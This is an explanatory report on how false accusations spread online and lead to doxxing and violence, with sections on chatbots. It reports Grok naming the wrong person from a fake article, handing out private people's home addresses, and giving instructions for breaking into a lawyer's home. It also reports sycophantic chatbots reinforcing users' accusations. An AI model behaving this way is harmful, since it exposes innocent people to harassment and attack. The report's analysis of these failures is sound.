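False accusations probably spread more easily in real crowds than in this one. Carol would have seen if Ben had declined to accuse the man, but on social media people who doubt a rumour mostly scroll past, so others don't see their doubt. Sharing also takes almost no effort, so people can pass on a name without having decided that it is right. But the theory implies that these cascades are fragile, because they rest on so little evidence that one trustworthy announcement can reverse them. The Tripathi rumour did collapse within hours of the police naming the real suspects.

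A chatbot that answers from social media posts is in Carol's position, except that it may not account for its own uncertainty. Its reply becomes one more accusation, and users may cite it as confirmation. A later search can retrieve the reply and the posts that cite it, so the next answer may be more confident even though nobody has learned anything new.

Parts of this loop have happened. After the Bondi Beach shooting in December 2025, Grok gave a false name, "Edward Crabtree", for the bystander who had disarmed one of the gunmen, and reportedly cited a fake news article, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1307*. The bystander was Ahmed al Ahmed. The error denied him credit rather than accusing an innocent person, but a fake article naming a killer could mislead a chatbot in the same way. The full loop, in which a chatbot retrieves posts that rely on its own earlier reply, would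 be hard to prove without the company's records of what each search returned.

Users usually can't check for a loop themselves. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied requests like "is this true?" that X users sent to Grok in January and February 2026. Only 30.4 per cent of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the remaining 9.8 per cent gave a verdict with no evidence. Someone reading "reports say" can't tell whether the reports are police statements or the rumour itself.

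### How far an accusation travels

When the sharing ratio, R, is below 1, N initial posts grow to a total of N ÷ (1 − R). The same cut in R therefore reduces the total more when R is close to 1. With 100 initial posts, cutting R from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total from 200 to 167, but cutting it from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the total from 1,000 to 500. Forwarding limits lower R by capping how many people a user can send a message to at once.

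The formula also shows when a chatbot's public replies would matter. Suppose R is 0.5 among human users, and for every ten posts the chatbot adds three public replies repeating the accusation. If people share those replies as readily as other posts, R rises to 0.8 and 100 initial posts become 500. If nobody shares the replies, there are still only 200 human posts, plus 60 replies. The low reach that Bobek and colleagues measured suggests the second case is usually closer, but the replies' reach wouldn't show whether they had persuaded undecided people to share the posts above them.

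Real sharing is much less regular than this model. Most posts get no shares, a few get thousands, and R falls as a story ages or runs out of new readers. One huge account can also matter more than R, as when Musk's post about the Nowak case showed the accusation directly to his followers. The model is useful for comparing measures but not for predicting the size of a particular cascade.

### Whether false claims spread further

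*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared how true and false claims spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. The researchers looked for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking websites, then traced the tweet each reply answered and everyone who had retweeted it. They found about 126,000 chains of retweets involving some three million people. The fact-checkers' verdicts agreed 95 to 98 per cent of the time.

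True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of chains of retweets spreading false claims routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The truth took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. After allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them, the researchers found that false claims were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted. The people who spread false claims had fewer followers on average, so well-connected users do not explain the difference. Automated accounts sped up true and false claims about equally. False claims also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust.

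Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random, so their selection might have produced the difference. The researchers therefore had three students check a further 13,240 chains that no fact-checker had covered, and found nearly identical results. This answers much of the worry, though both samples include only claims that somebody could check afterwards. Neither the seven subject categories, which include politics, business and terrorism, nor the published comparisons separate accusations against individuals from other claims, so the 70 per cent figure can't be applied with any confidence to false accusations against a person.

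*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) later reanalysed Twitter data and found that when true and false stories had reached the same number of people, their patterns of spread were indistinguishable. According to Stanford News (2021), some had hoped that platforms could identify false stories by the unusually long chains of people they passed through, and then warn readers. The finding removes that hope but fits the sharing model well, because it suggests that false claims differ from true ones mainly in how readily each reader passes them on.

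### Whether anger helps

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, tested whether people share posts more when the language is both moral and emotional. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted the words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones. Each additional such word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. If the words caused the extra sharing, they could greatly increase how far an accusation spreads. For example, if each post led to an average of 0.9 new posts instead of 0.75, 100 initial posts would grow to 1,000 in total instead of 400.

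Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) made the first serious challenge in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*. They applied the same method to six other collections of tweets and found the effect in only two, before adding any controls. They then counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. This meaningless measure predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five it did better than the moral-emotional words alone. They argued that very large social media datasets contain many accidental correlations, so a significant result proves little about causes.

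Later work has restored some confidence in the effect, though at a smaller size. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original study with 849,266 tweets and found 15 per cent more sharing per word. Combining 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12 per cent. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead of a dictionary and found that moral content went with more retweets in seven of nine collections. The second paper is work in progress, and its larger estimates measure something slightly different. All of these studies are mostly correlational, so they show that the pattern is common but do not fully answer the complaint about X, Y and Z.

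The closest evidence on blame comes from *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025), which analysed 189,872 posts about 105 events on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. In events about the conduct of frontline officials such as police officers, each additional moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with 34 per cent more reposts. In disputes about education policy, where people tend to blame institutions, the increase was 4 per cent. In cases of gender-based violence, posts with more of these words got about 16 per cent fewer reposts.

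The comparison between officials and policy suggests that anger spreads most when people can blame a particular person. This may not hold everywhere, since the pattern reversed for accusations about violence against women, which also concern particular people. Chinese moderation may explain some of the differences, because censors may tolerate anger at one officer more than anger at a policy. The study also doesn't separate true accusations from false ones.

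### How people treat a chatbot's verdict

A chatbot's confirmation can raise R only if people take it seriously, and many do. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that between February and September 2025, X users sent Grok and Perplexity about 1.67 million English-language requests to check claims, or 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two. Some requests were jokes or taunts, and Wack and Warren classed about a quarter of the requests in their own study as rhetorical or as containing no question.

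Asking Grok to check a claim isn't unreasonable. In the later figures from Renault and colleagues that Wack and Warren report, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time across 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. In an earlier version based on 100 posts, the gap was wider, with Grok at 54.5 per cent and the fact-checkers at 64. Both samples are small, and the low agreement among the professionals suggests that many of the posts were hard to judge. The first hours after a killing are a harder test, because the right answer is often to name nobody.

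Grok rarely abstained in Wack and Warren's data. Among the 24,439 questioned posts for which they had an answer, Grok rated 40 per cent true, 37.9 per cent false and 20 per cent mixed, and declined to judge only 2.1 per cent. Many of these posts were probably checkable, so the last figure doesn't measure how Grok handles unknown suspects.

Grok's answers also tend to come before any human correction. The main human check on X is Community Notes, which are short corrections that users write and that appear under a post once contributors with differing rating records rate them as helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok typically replied within three minutes of a request, whereas the median helpful note appeared 21 hours after the post. Asking Grok may also be replacing Community Notes. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated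 how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. Something else may have caused the drop, but with fewer human checkers, fewer people would be in a position to notice that the wrong person had been named.

In Renault and colleagues' experiment with 1,592 Americans, seeing an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which chatbot had given the verdict, responses to Grok split along party lines. The accuracy gains suggest that AI fact-checks could do good. The LSE USAPP blog's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion from an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans saw simulated posts endorsing mostly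 false statements by President Trump.

The same power to persuade makes a wrong verdict dangerous. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which an older model correctly identified 90 per cent of false headlines, but its checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. If this carries over to accusations, a chatbot could harm an innocent person by calling a rumour about them unconfirmed, because the answer repeats the name and makes the charge sound possibly true.

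That remains untested. These experiments used political claims, and most people already have political opinions that limit how far a chatbot can move them. Few readers know anything about a private person accused of a crime, so the chatbot's verdict may be almost the only information they have. Researchers could test this safely with invented people, by comparing how many participants would share an accusation after a chatbot confirms it, calls it unconfirmed or declines to discuss the person.

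## How a name becomes an address: what doxxing research shows

A widely spread accusation gives strangers a name, but they still need a way to reach the person. Much of the information they need is already public but scattered. A local government may publish who owns each house, an employer may list its staff online, and a forum may still show a comment someone wrote under their own name ten years ago. Each record reveals little by itself, but people can use the shared name to combine them into a file on one person.

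Data brokers are companies that collect and sell personal information. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, describes how brokers copy public records, link each one to a particular person and sell the result, often for a few dollars or even cents. Finding someone's paper records used to require knowing roughly where they lived and visiting a government office. A broker's customer now needs little more than a name, and perhaps an approximate age to distinguish between people who share it.

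Matching records to a name can go wrong when two people share it, much as Google's summary attributed another man's convictions to Ashley MacIsaac. Even when the match is correct, if a crowd starts from a mistaken name, the broker will supply the address, employer and relatives of somebody who did nothing. After the Charlottesville march, strangers posted the correct home address of Kyle Quinn, who had been falsely accused.

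A stranger who checks such a file will find that the details fit together, because they all describe the same innocent person. None of them is evidence of guilt, since an innocent man's address is as easy to find as a guilty man's. But they may still convince people. In *Doxing*, Douglas (2016) suggests that documents make doxxing particularly harmful because people can't dismiss them as gossip. He gives the example of Dorian Satoshi Nakamoto, whom Newsweek identified in 2014 as Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. Dorian Nakamoto repeatedly denied it but still lost his obscurity.

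### Anonymity, obscurity and credibility

The philosopher Douglas starts from the sociologist Gary Marx's list of ways to identify someone, such as by legal name, address, pseudonym or regular habit. Douglas defines doxxing as publishing one of these identifiers in a way that verifiably connects it to another. He then classifies doxxing by what the person loses. *Doxxing*, a review of the research, rates this classification as the most sophisticated.

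| Kind of doxxing | What it reveals | What the person loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deanonymising | Who is behind a pseudonym or an unnamed figure | Anonymity | The blog Gawker named the man behind "Violentacrez", a notorious Reddit account |
| Targeting | Where to find someone physically | Obscurity | Strangers published police officers' home addresses after the Nowak footage came out |
| Delegitimising | Private information meant to damage a reputation | Credibility | Critics dug up posts that the reporter Sabrina Schnur had written as a teenager |

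Delegitimising doxxing gives strangers a motive for harassing someone, and targeting doxxing gives them the means. In a misattribution cascade, the false accusation already provides the motive, so strangers may need only an address. The mistake often happens during deanonymising, as when people attached the name Steve Grove to a masked agent in Minneapolis. The private details published after that are accurate but belong to the wrong person.

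### What the posted files contained

Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues published the first large measurement of doxxing, *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame*, in 2017. Over about 13 weeks in 2016 and early 2017, they collected 1,737,887 posts from Pastebin, a site where people share text anonymously, and from the forums 4chan and 8chan. A program trained on known examples flagged 5,530 posts, about 0.3 per cent, as doxxing files. Removing duplicates left 4,528. In a test, about a fifth of the files the program flagged were not doxxing files, so the totals are approximate.

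The researchers then read 464 of the files themselves. Ninety per cent contained an address of some kind, 61 per cent a telephone number and 54 per cent an email address. Half contained information about the victim's family, so naming the wrong person would often have exposed innocent relatives too. The victims were mostly young men, with an average age of about 22, and the youngest was ten. Many were active on gaming or hacking sites, so they may have had little in common with private people whom crowds blame for crimes in the news.

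Some files gave the doxxer's reasons for targeting the victim, and the researchers could identify a motive in 132 of them. In 68 the motive was justice, meaning that the victim had supposedly wronged a third party, for example by cheating other members of a forum. It was revenge for something done to the doxxer in 52, showing off or rivalry in seven, and politics in five. Justice, the most common stated motive, is also the one that a misattribution cascade gives people. The study didn't test whether the accusations were true.

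It did indirectly test whether the personal details were accurate. Of 36 files that gave both a US postal address and an IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection and its rough location), 32 had the two in the same area. This suggests that most files described one real person. But a file on a wrongly accused person would pass the same test, so the result can't show that doxxers had found the person they meant to punish.

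The researchers also revisited the social media accounts that the files listed, and recorded which ones had closed or become more private.

| Accounts | Number | Closed or more private |
|---|---|---|
| Random Instagram accounts | 13,392 | 0.1% |
| Doxxed, Instagram, summer 2016 | 87 | 17.2% |
| Doxxed, Instagram, winter 2016–17 | 141 | 5.7% |
| Doxxed, Facebook, summer 2016 | 191 | 22.0% |
| Doxxed, Facebook, winter 2016–17 | 361 | 3.0% |
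| Doxxed, Twitter, both periods | 305 | 6.9% |

About 36 per cent of the moves towards privacy came within a day of the file appearing, and 91 per cent within a week. Some of the random accounts were abandoned, which probably exaggerates the contrast but is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Closing an account also cuts victims off from friends.

Snyder and colleagues credit the winter improvement to changes Facebook and Instagram made between summer and winter, which hid more abusive comments. That is plausible, but the summer files came only from Pastebin, while the winter files also came from 4chan and 8chan, so the two groups of victims may have differed. Some of the numbers are also small, since 5.7 per cent of 141 accounts is only eight. Hiding comments also doesn't remove the doxxing files, and 978 of the 1,122 posted on Pastebin in the summer were still there a month later.

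### How many people it happens to

Most surveys count doxxing together with other abuse. *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), by the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, surveyed US adults in early 2024. It found that 22 per cent had experienced severe harassment on social media in the previous 12 months, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. "Severe" covered doxxing, physical threats, stalking, sustained harassment, sexual harassment and swatting (making a hoax emergency call to send armed police to someone's home).

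Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) reports a survey of 10,000 American women, conducted that January with the National Organization for Women. Twenty-seven per cent said they had ever personally experienced online harassment. The questionnaire listed doxxing as one kind of harassment, but the report gives no separate rate for it. A more relevant finding is that 10 per cent said having their personal information available online had negatively affected them "in any way". Seven per cent of the women reported online harassment as a result, and 4 per cent reported physical abuse.

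Those last figures are alarming, but they need care because the question would cover a violent former partner who looked up an address as well as a crowd of strangers. About 40 per cent of the women who reported abuse said some of it came from a person they knew. Incogni also sells a service that removes people's data from brokers' websites, so it benefits from public worry. Its finding about awareness is perhaps more useful. Only 24 per cent of the women thought their personal information was publicly available, and 36 per cent weren't sure, but Incogni's earlier studies of brokers' sites found information on more than half of the women they covered.

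The best available figure for doxxing alone is lower than any of these. In an online survey of just over 1,000 American adults in September 2025, about 4 per cent said they had been doxxed at some point, the same share as in 2024. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 5 per cent. None of these surveys reports how many victims had first been falsely accused, so they can't show how often misattribution leads to doxxing.

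### What chatbots change

A chatbot with web search can link a name to a home address for anyone who types the name. Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025) describes a test in which reporters gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Ten replies contained the person's current home address, seven an old address and four a correct workplace. Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives that the reporters had not requested, and it refused outright only once. xAI, Grok's maker, didn't respond to questions.

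In about a dozen cases, Grok returned addresses and other details for somebody else, often a person with a similar name. New residents may also have moved into the seven old addresses. A crowd using these replies to find a wrongly accused person would therefore often have gone to the home of a second innocent person. The test was small and journalists chose the names, so the proportions are rough, but either kind of result is dangerous.

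ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests in Dupré's test. In January 2026, Sherman ran a weaker test, asking those three and Meta AI for "someone's home address" without giving a name. All four refused at first. When he asked where else he might look, Gemini named several people-search companies, while ChatGPT described the kinds of places where addresses appear. He acknowledges that a determined person could have found the same information with a search engine, but a chatbot reduces the effort.

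Chatbots do not always refuse to give out personal details. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) describes how the chatbot produced both for a journalist, though they were out of date. RBC-Ukraine reports that people sent a man screenshots in which Gemini had apparently given his personal number as a company's official support contact. The only known source for the number was a comment he had posted on a question-and-answer site 11 years earlier. Nobody had accused him of anything, but an AI system could attach a stranger's number to a false accusation in the same way.

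Grok has also explained how to break into a person's home. On 8 July 2025 an X user asked it for instructions for entering the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer who often argues about politics on the site, and Grok provided them, Lubin reported for The Independent, a British newspaper. According to WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, Grok also used the times of Stancil's posts to estimate when he would probably be asleep. Other users joined in, and Stancil complained of "hundreds and hundreds" of posts about attacking him.

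This case did not begin with a false accusation, and Stancil already had a public following. It is still relevant because Grok answered in public, so one hostile user's request produced advice that anyone in the thread could read. Grok inferred Stancil's sleeping hours from his own posts, not from data sold by a broker. In an explanation that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI blamed several lines in Grok's instructions, including one to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply. A chatbot with that instruction would be especially likely to help the crowd in a thread about a supposed murderer, where many posts are angry.

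Language models can also find the name itself. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names on LinkedIn. They removed the names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person based on their posts. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers note that the agent relied on clues a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main change is in cost. They withheld the agent and its exact instructions to prevent misuse.

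These conditions were favourable to the agent. People who link to their own LinkedIn pages haven't tried very hard to hide, and everyone in the test had a page to find. When the agent gave a name, it was right 90 per cent of the time, but that share would fall if many of the targets had no such page. Suppose only one target in ten had one, and the agent still named a wrong person in 7 per cent of all searches. In 1,000 searches, it would correctly name about 67 of the 100 people who could be found and give about 70 wrong names, so more than half of its names would be wrong. When the agent declines to give a name, this protects innocent people only if the user accepts it, and an angry user can try again.

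### Exposure as accountability

Some people defend doxxing as a way to hold wrongdoers to account when nobody else will. Masked officials who use force can be very hard to hold responsible if their agency won't name them. Extremists and abusers can use pseudonyms to avoid consequences. Douglas also cites the "human flesh search engine", Chinese internet users who search for evidence of corruption. In one case, someone anonymously released records showing that local officials had spent public money on visits to tourist attractions abroad, and the authorities opened an investigation.

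Many people accept this reasoning. In the September 2025 survey, 38 per cent agreed that doxxing is sometimes justified when the target has harmed others, and 30 per cent thought it fair when someone has committed a crime and escaped legal consequences. Both statements presume guilt, as did the people who threatened Christi Hill.

Douglas accepts exposure only when it reveals wrongdoing that affects the public, and only as much as is needed to establish that wrongdoing. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, and argues that they should use their own name so that others can hold them responsible. By this standard, publishing a name may be justified, but publishing a home address is not, because it deliberately raises the risk of physical harm. In a later chapter, *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech*, he defends some exposure of people who spread hate speech,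 but not the release of every kind of personal information. Molas's literature review, *Doxing* (2025), found that scholars still disagree about the ethics.

Even a narrow defence of doxxing depends on identifying the right person. Suppose exposing a guilty person does good worth B, after subtracting any excessive punishment, and exposing an innocent person does harm H. Exposure then does more good than harm on average only if the probability that the identification is right is greater than H ÷ (H + B). If H is nine times B, that probability must be above 90 per cent. A resemblance that a crowd found by searching thousands of photographs is far less likely than that to identify the right person.

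H depends on the size of the audience. A wrong name that goes only to a police watchdog or a newspaper editor may lead to no more than an awkward interview, because somebody can check it before anyone acts. If H is only a ninth of B, a 10 per cent chance of being right is enough. The Sedition Hunters reported privately, sending names to the FBI and keeping them off Twitter. Keeping a name private doesn't guarantee the person's safety, since Robert Dillon went to jail although the police never asked the public to identify him, but it leaves time to correct a mistake before a crowd arrives.

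Chatbots make publishing a name more like publishing an address. Douglas recognised in 2016 that a name makes the rest easier to find, but someone still had to search for it then. Grok gave the current home address for ten of Dupré's 33 names in response to a simple request. Brokers already sold addresses cheaply in the United States, so this is a change of degree, but a person who publishes a name to an angry audience can now expect some readers to have the address within minutes.

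## How attention turns into threats and violence

Most people who see a false accusation do nothing. Some share it, a few contact the accused person, and a very small number go further. Nobody has counted what happens to victims of misattribution cascades, so this order of frequency is based on general surveys of harassment and cases that reporters have followed.

Abuse is the most common harm, and threats come next. The Pew Research Center's *The State of Online Harassment* (2021) reports that 31 per cent of American adults surveyed said someone had called them offensive names online, and 14 per cent said someone had physically threatened them. Calls to employers are probably rarer, because the caller has to find out where the person works. Victims who flee their homes usually do so because they or the police took a threat seriously, as happened with Christi Hill.

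False police reports are rarer still, but they can be fatal. In December 2017, two players of an online game quarrelled over a small bet, and one asked a man known for hoax calls to get armed police sent to the other's house. The address was out of date. Officers surrounded the home of Andrew Finch, a 28-year-old in Wichita, Kansas, who had nothing to do with the game, and one of them shot him dead when he came to the door.

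Direct assaults and killings seem to be very rare when an accusation reaches strangers scattered across a country, and much less rare when it reaches the victim's neighbours. Victims can also die by suicide. *Introducing Vigilant Audiences* (Trottier, Gabdulhakov and Huang, 2020) describes a 68-year-old Dutch woman who was filmed pocketing someone else's wallet. She turned herself in to the police, but the footage then drew another half a million views and vicious comments, and she killed herself shortly afterwards. Although she had taken the wallet, the punishment was out of all proportion to the theft.

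### Why a crowd feels entitled to act

Daniel Trottier, a sociologist in Rotterdam, defines digital vigilantism as people taking offence at something another person has done and retaliating through phones and social media. In an earlier article he called this the weaponisation of visibility, because the main punishment is unwanted attention. Participants typically believe they are upholding justice. In a misattribution cascade, the offence may well be real but blamed on the wrong person. Proving that person innocent therefore doesn't end the anger, and the crowd may look for someone else to accuse.

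Trottier and colleagues also explain how the punishment becomes so severe. Each person contributes something that seems fair or nearly harmless on its own, such as watching a video or writing one angry comment. A stranger who believed that Hill was a murderer might have thought a single furious message mild, but Hill received thousands. Nobody in a crowd decides the total punishment or has the authority to end it, as a court does.

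Susan Benesch, an American legal scholar who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, defines dangerous speech as expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. To judge the risk, she looks at the message, the speaker, the audience, the medium and the historical and social context. Such speech often claims that the target is attacking the audience's own people, especially women or children, which makes violence look like defence.

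By Benesch's conditions, a chatbot's accusation can be dangerous even if its wording is dull. A flat sentence naming someone as the man who shot two firefighters contains no insult or call to action, but its readers may already be furious, and many of them consider the chatbot neutral. The conditions aren't weighted, so they can't give a probability of violence, and they concern groups more than individuals. But crowds often treat an accused person as a representative of a group, as when Sunil Tripathi's family received anti-Islamic messages.

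Some people are ready to commit violence before they have a specific target. In July 2025 many Americans believed that the government was hiding a list of clients of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The Justice Department had just announced that it had found no such list. According to charging documents described by Court Watch, a news site that covers American court filings, a Florida man told Grok on X that he would kill everyone on it. His post began "Well @grok you're wrong", so the chatbot had apparently contradicted him before he made the threat. Investigators reported that he took responsibility for the threats and expressed remorse. Nobody could have said who was on the supposed list, so anyone whom a rumour or a chatbot named as a client could have become a target.

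### One viewer in a million

Even a tiny rate of violence matters when the audience is large enough. Suppose that each viewer of an accusation has a probability p of attacking the accused person, and that the viewers decide independently. The chance that none of n viewers acts is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that somebody does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million, the results are as follows.

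| Viewers | Expected number who act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

An accusation spread to a large audience can be more likely than not to set off an attack, even if almost nobody in that audience is violent. Something like this happened in December 2016, when a man drove from North Carolina to a pizzeria in Washington to free children who, according to a conspiracy theory, were held captive there. He fired a rifle inside and hit nobody. The theory had a huge audience, and he seems to have been the only person in it who arrived with a gun and used it.

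The rate of one in a million is only an illustration, and the cases suggest that it is too high for physical attacks. If only a tenth of Elon Musk's 240 million followers saw his post about the wrongly named Southampton officer, that rate would imply about 24 attackers, but the reporting describes none. View counts also overstate how many people might act, because they include repeat visits and people who think the claim is false. A statistical rule of thumb gives a more cautious estimate. If an event with a fixed probability does not occur in N independent trials, its probability is very likely below 3 ÷ N. If false accusations had reached 30 million people without an attack, each viewer's probability of attacking would very likely be below about one in ten million. An accusation with a million viewers could still have up to about a 10 per cent chance of leading to an attack.

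A fixed rate is also unrealistic, since some accusations provoke far more anger than others. Suppose that nine accusations in ten provoke nobody to violence, while the tenth provokes ten viewers in every million. The average is still one viewer in a million, but the chance that an accusation with a million viewers leads to an attack falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. When an attack does happen, the victim faces about ten attackers.

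Distance also affects how likely a reader is to attack, because a neighbour can reach the accused person much more easily than someone in another country can. View counts are therefore a poor guide to danger. Suppose one in 10,000 readers in the same town would attack, compared with one in 100 million elsewhere. A message that reaches 10,000 townspeople would then carry a 63 per cent chance of an attack, while a post that reaches a million distant strangers would carry a 1 per cent chance.

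The assumption of independence fails most badly when people can see one another act. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once enough others have started. The first person needs no other rioters, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which sets off the second, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the second person needs two other rioters instead of one, the riot stops at a single person, although the two crowds are almost identical. A real crowd's behavior may depend on a few people who go first or who persuade the others that everyone is joining in.

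### Where rumour ended in death

Rumours that strangers were stealing children, often to sell their organs, led crowds in India to kill between 40 and 50 people by mid-2019. Much of the fear began with a Pakistani child-safety film. It showed a child being snatched off the street and then returned, but the version that circulated in India left out the return, according to the Commonwealth Round Table, which reports on Commonwealth affairs. In Maharashtra, a crowd lynched five members of a nomadic community after one of them spoke to a child. In Tripura, a mob killed Sukanta Chakrabarty, whom the state government had hired to tell villagers that the rumours were false.

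People then took the killings as evidence for the rumour. A Tripura police officer said that videos of mobs attacking supposed kidnappers in other states had circulated for weeks before the violence in Tripura. Viewers apparently reasoned that a crowd wouldn't beat a man for nothing, so each attack made the next more likely.

In *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, Banaji and Bhat investigated who passes on such messages and why. Between November 2018 and August 2019, their team spoke to about 275 WhatsApp users in four large states through 65 long interviews and 16 focus groups. They also examined more than 1,000 messages that people had chosen to show them. One that circulated repeatedly showed what appeared to be children's bodies under sheets, in a picture the researchers believe came from a conflict in the Middle East. A voiceover claimed that organ thieves had killed the children and had since moved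 into the area, and it told everyone to forward the warning.

The people who forwarded these rumours were overwhelmingly men, and their reasons were mostly not hateful. Some thought they had a civic duty to pass on warnings, even unverified ones, or to confront suspicious outsiders. Others wanted their community to see them as the first with local news. Trust in the sender mattered more than the content, and people who doubted a message often kept quiet out of respect for the sender. One student in Pune said an experienced user could judge a post from its first two lines. Checking a second source did not always help, because television channels sometimes carried the same false stories.

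Banaji and Bhat contrast the kidnapping rumours with the killings over alleged cow slaughter, whose victims were largely Muslims and Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system). In the cow slaughter cases, they found that prejudice did more to spread the lies than ignorance or illiteracy, and that educated, technically skilled men from the upper and middle castes were among the most likely to spread them. Victims of the kidnapping rumours came from every community and could be attacked simply for being strangers.

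This research provides good evidence about why people forward messages, but weaker evidence about why they kill. The participants were ordinary users, none of whom admitted to deliberately spreading falsehoods, and WhatsApp's encryption prevented the researchers from tracing how messages spread.

The killings in Acatlán, a small town in the Mexican state of Puebla, show how a rumour can lead a crowd to murder within a few hours. BBC's *Burned to death because of a rumour on WhatsApp* reconstructs the events. In August 2018 a message warned of "a plague of child kidnappers" and described children found with their organs removed. On 29 August, residents accosted Ricardo Flores, a 21-year-old law student, and his uncle Alberto, a farmer, near a primary school. The two had come to buy building supplies. Police took them to the station for disturbing the peace, and seeing the arrest seems to have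 convinced people that the rumour was true.

More than 100 people gathered outside. The officers repeatedly told them that the men were minor offenders, not kidnappers. Meanwhile, one man livestreamed the scene on Facebook and appealed to the town to come, another rang the town hall's bells, and a third used a loudspeaker to collect money for petrol. The crowd then forced the gate, beat the two men and set them on fire. Ricardo's mother watched the livestream from Baltimore and typed a plea that the men were innocent.

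In Granovetter's terms, the bells, the loudspeaker and the livestream showed hesitant people that others had already joined. Anyone who gave money for petrol helped with the killing without physically attacking anyone. The attackers made little effort to hide, which suggests that they expected approval, or at least no punishment. Mexico News Daily's *20 arrest warrants expected after Facebook video identifies lynch mob* reports that the livestream helped the authorities identify many of them.

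None of these killings involved a chatbot. They are relevant to AI because they show what a false accusation can do when it reaches people who live near the victim, believe they are protecting children and don't expect the police to do so. A chatbot that named someone as a kidnapper in reply to a worried parent in such a town would be giving a target to people who were already close to violence.

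### Whether online anger causes attacks

In these cases the rumour and the violence came close together, but the timing doesn't show how much social media contributed, because people also use it more when they are angry for other reasons. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz tried to separate the effect of social media from that of existing anger in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), a study of attacks on refugees in Germany in 2015 and 2016.

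Müller and Schwarz measured how much hostility was circulating each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook than in similar towns where fewer did, as would be expected if hostile posts cause attacks. Heavy Facebook users may differ from other people, however, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at periods when Facebook or a town's internet connection broke down. An outage cuts people off from the posts without changing their opinions or the national news. During outages, the extra attacks in towns with heavy Facebook use largely disappeared.

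The outages are the strongest part of the design, because people hostile to refugees didn't choose when they happened. But outages are rare and short, so the result depends on relatively few attacks. The measure of local Facebook use drew criticism as soon as the press covered the research in 2018. Facebook doesn't publish its number of users by town, so Müller and Schwarz estimated it from people who interacted with Nutella's Facebook page and showed where they lived. These people may not resemble other users. The record of attacks came from campaign groups, which may hear of more incidents in well-connected towns.

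Their method also measures differences between towns and removes anything that affects the whole country in the same week. If online hostility raised violence equally everywhere, the increase wouldn't appear in the results, and if it only moved attacks from one town to another, that could look like an increase. The results therefore can't show what share of all attacks Facebook caused, but they support the narrower conclusion that exposure to hostile posts probably made some attacks happen where they otherwise wouldn't have. The posts were about refugees in general, not a named person, so the size of the effect can't be applied to cases where someone is wrongly accused.

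### When one user is enough

A false accusation can lead to violence without spreading widely if one person who reads it is prepared to act and knows where the accused lives. A chatbot can contribute by confirming a suspicion its user already has. Models trained to please people tend to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In a long conversation, the chatbot's earlier agreement also becomes part of the text on which it bases its next reply. The user and the chatbot can therefore reinforce the accusation for months, with no one else in the conversation to object.

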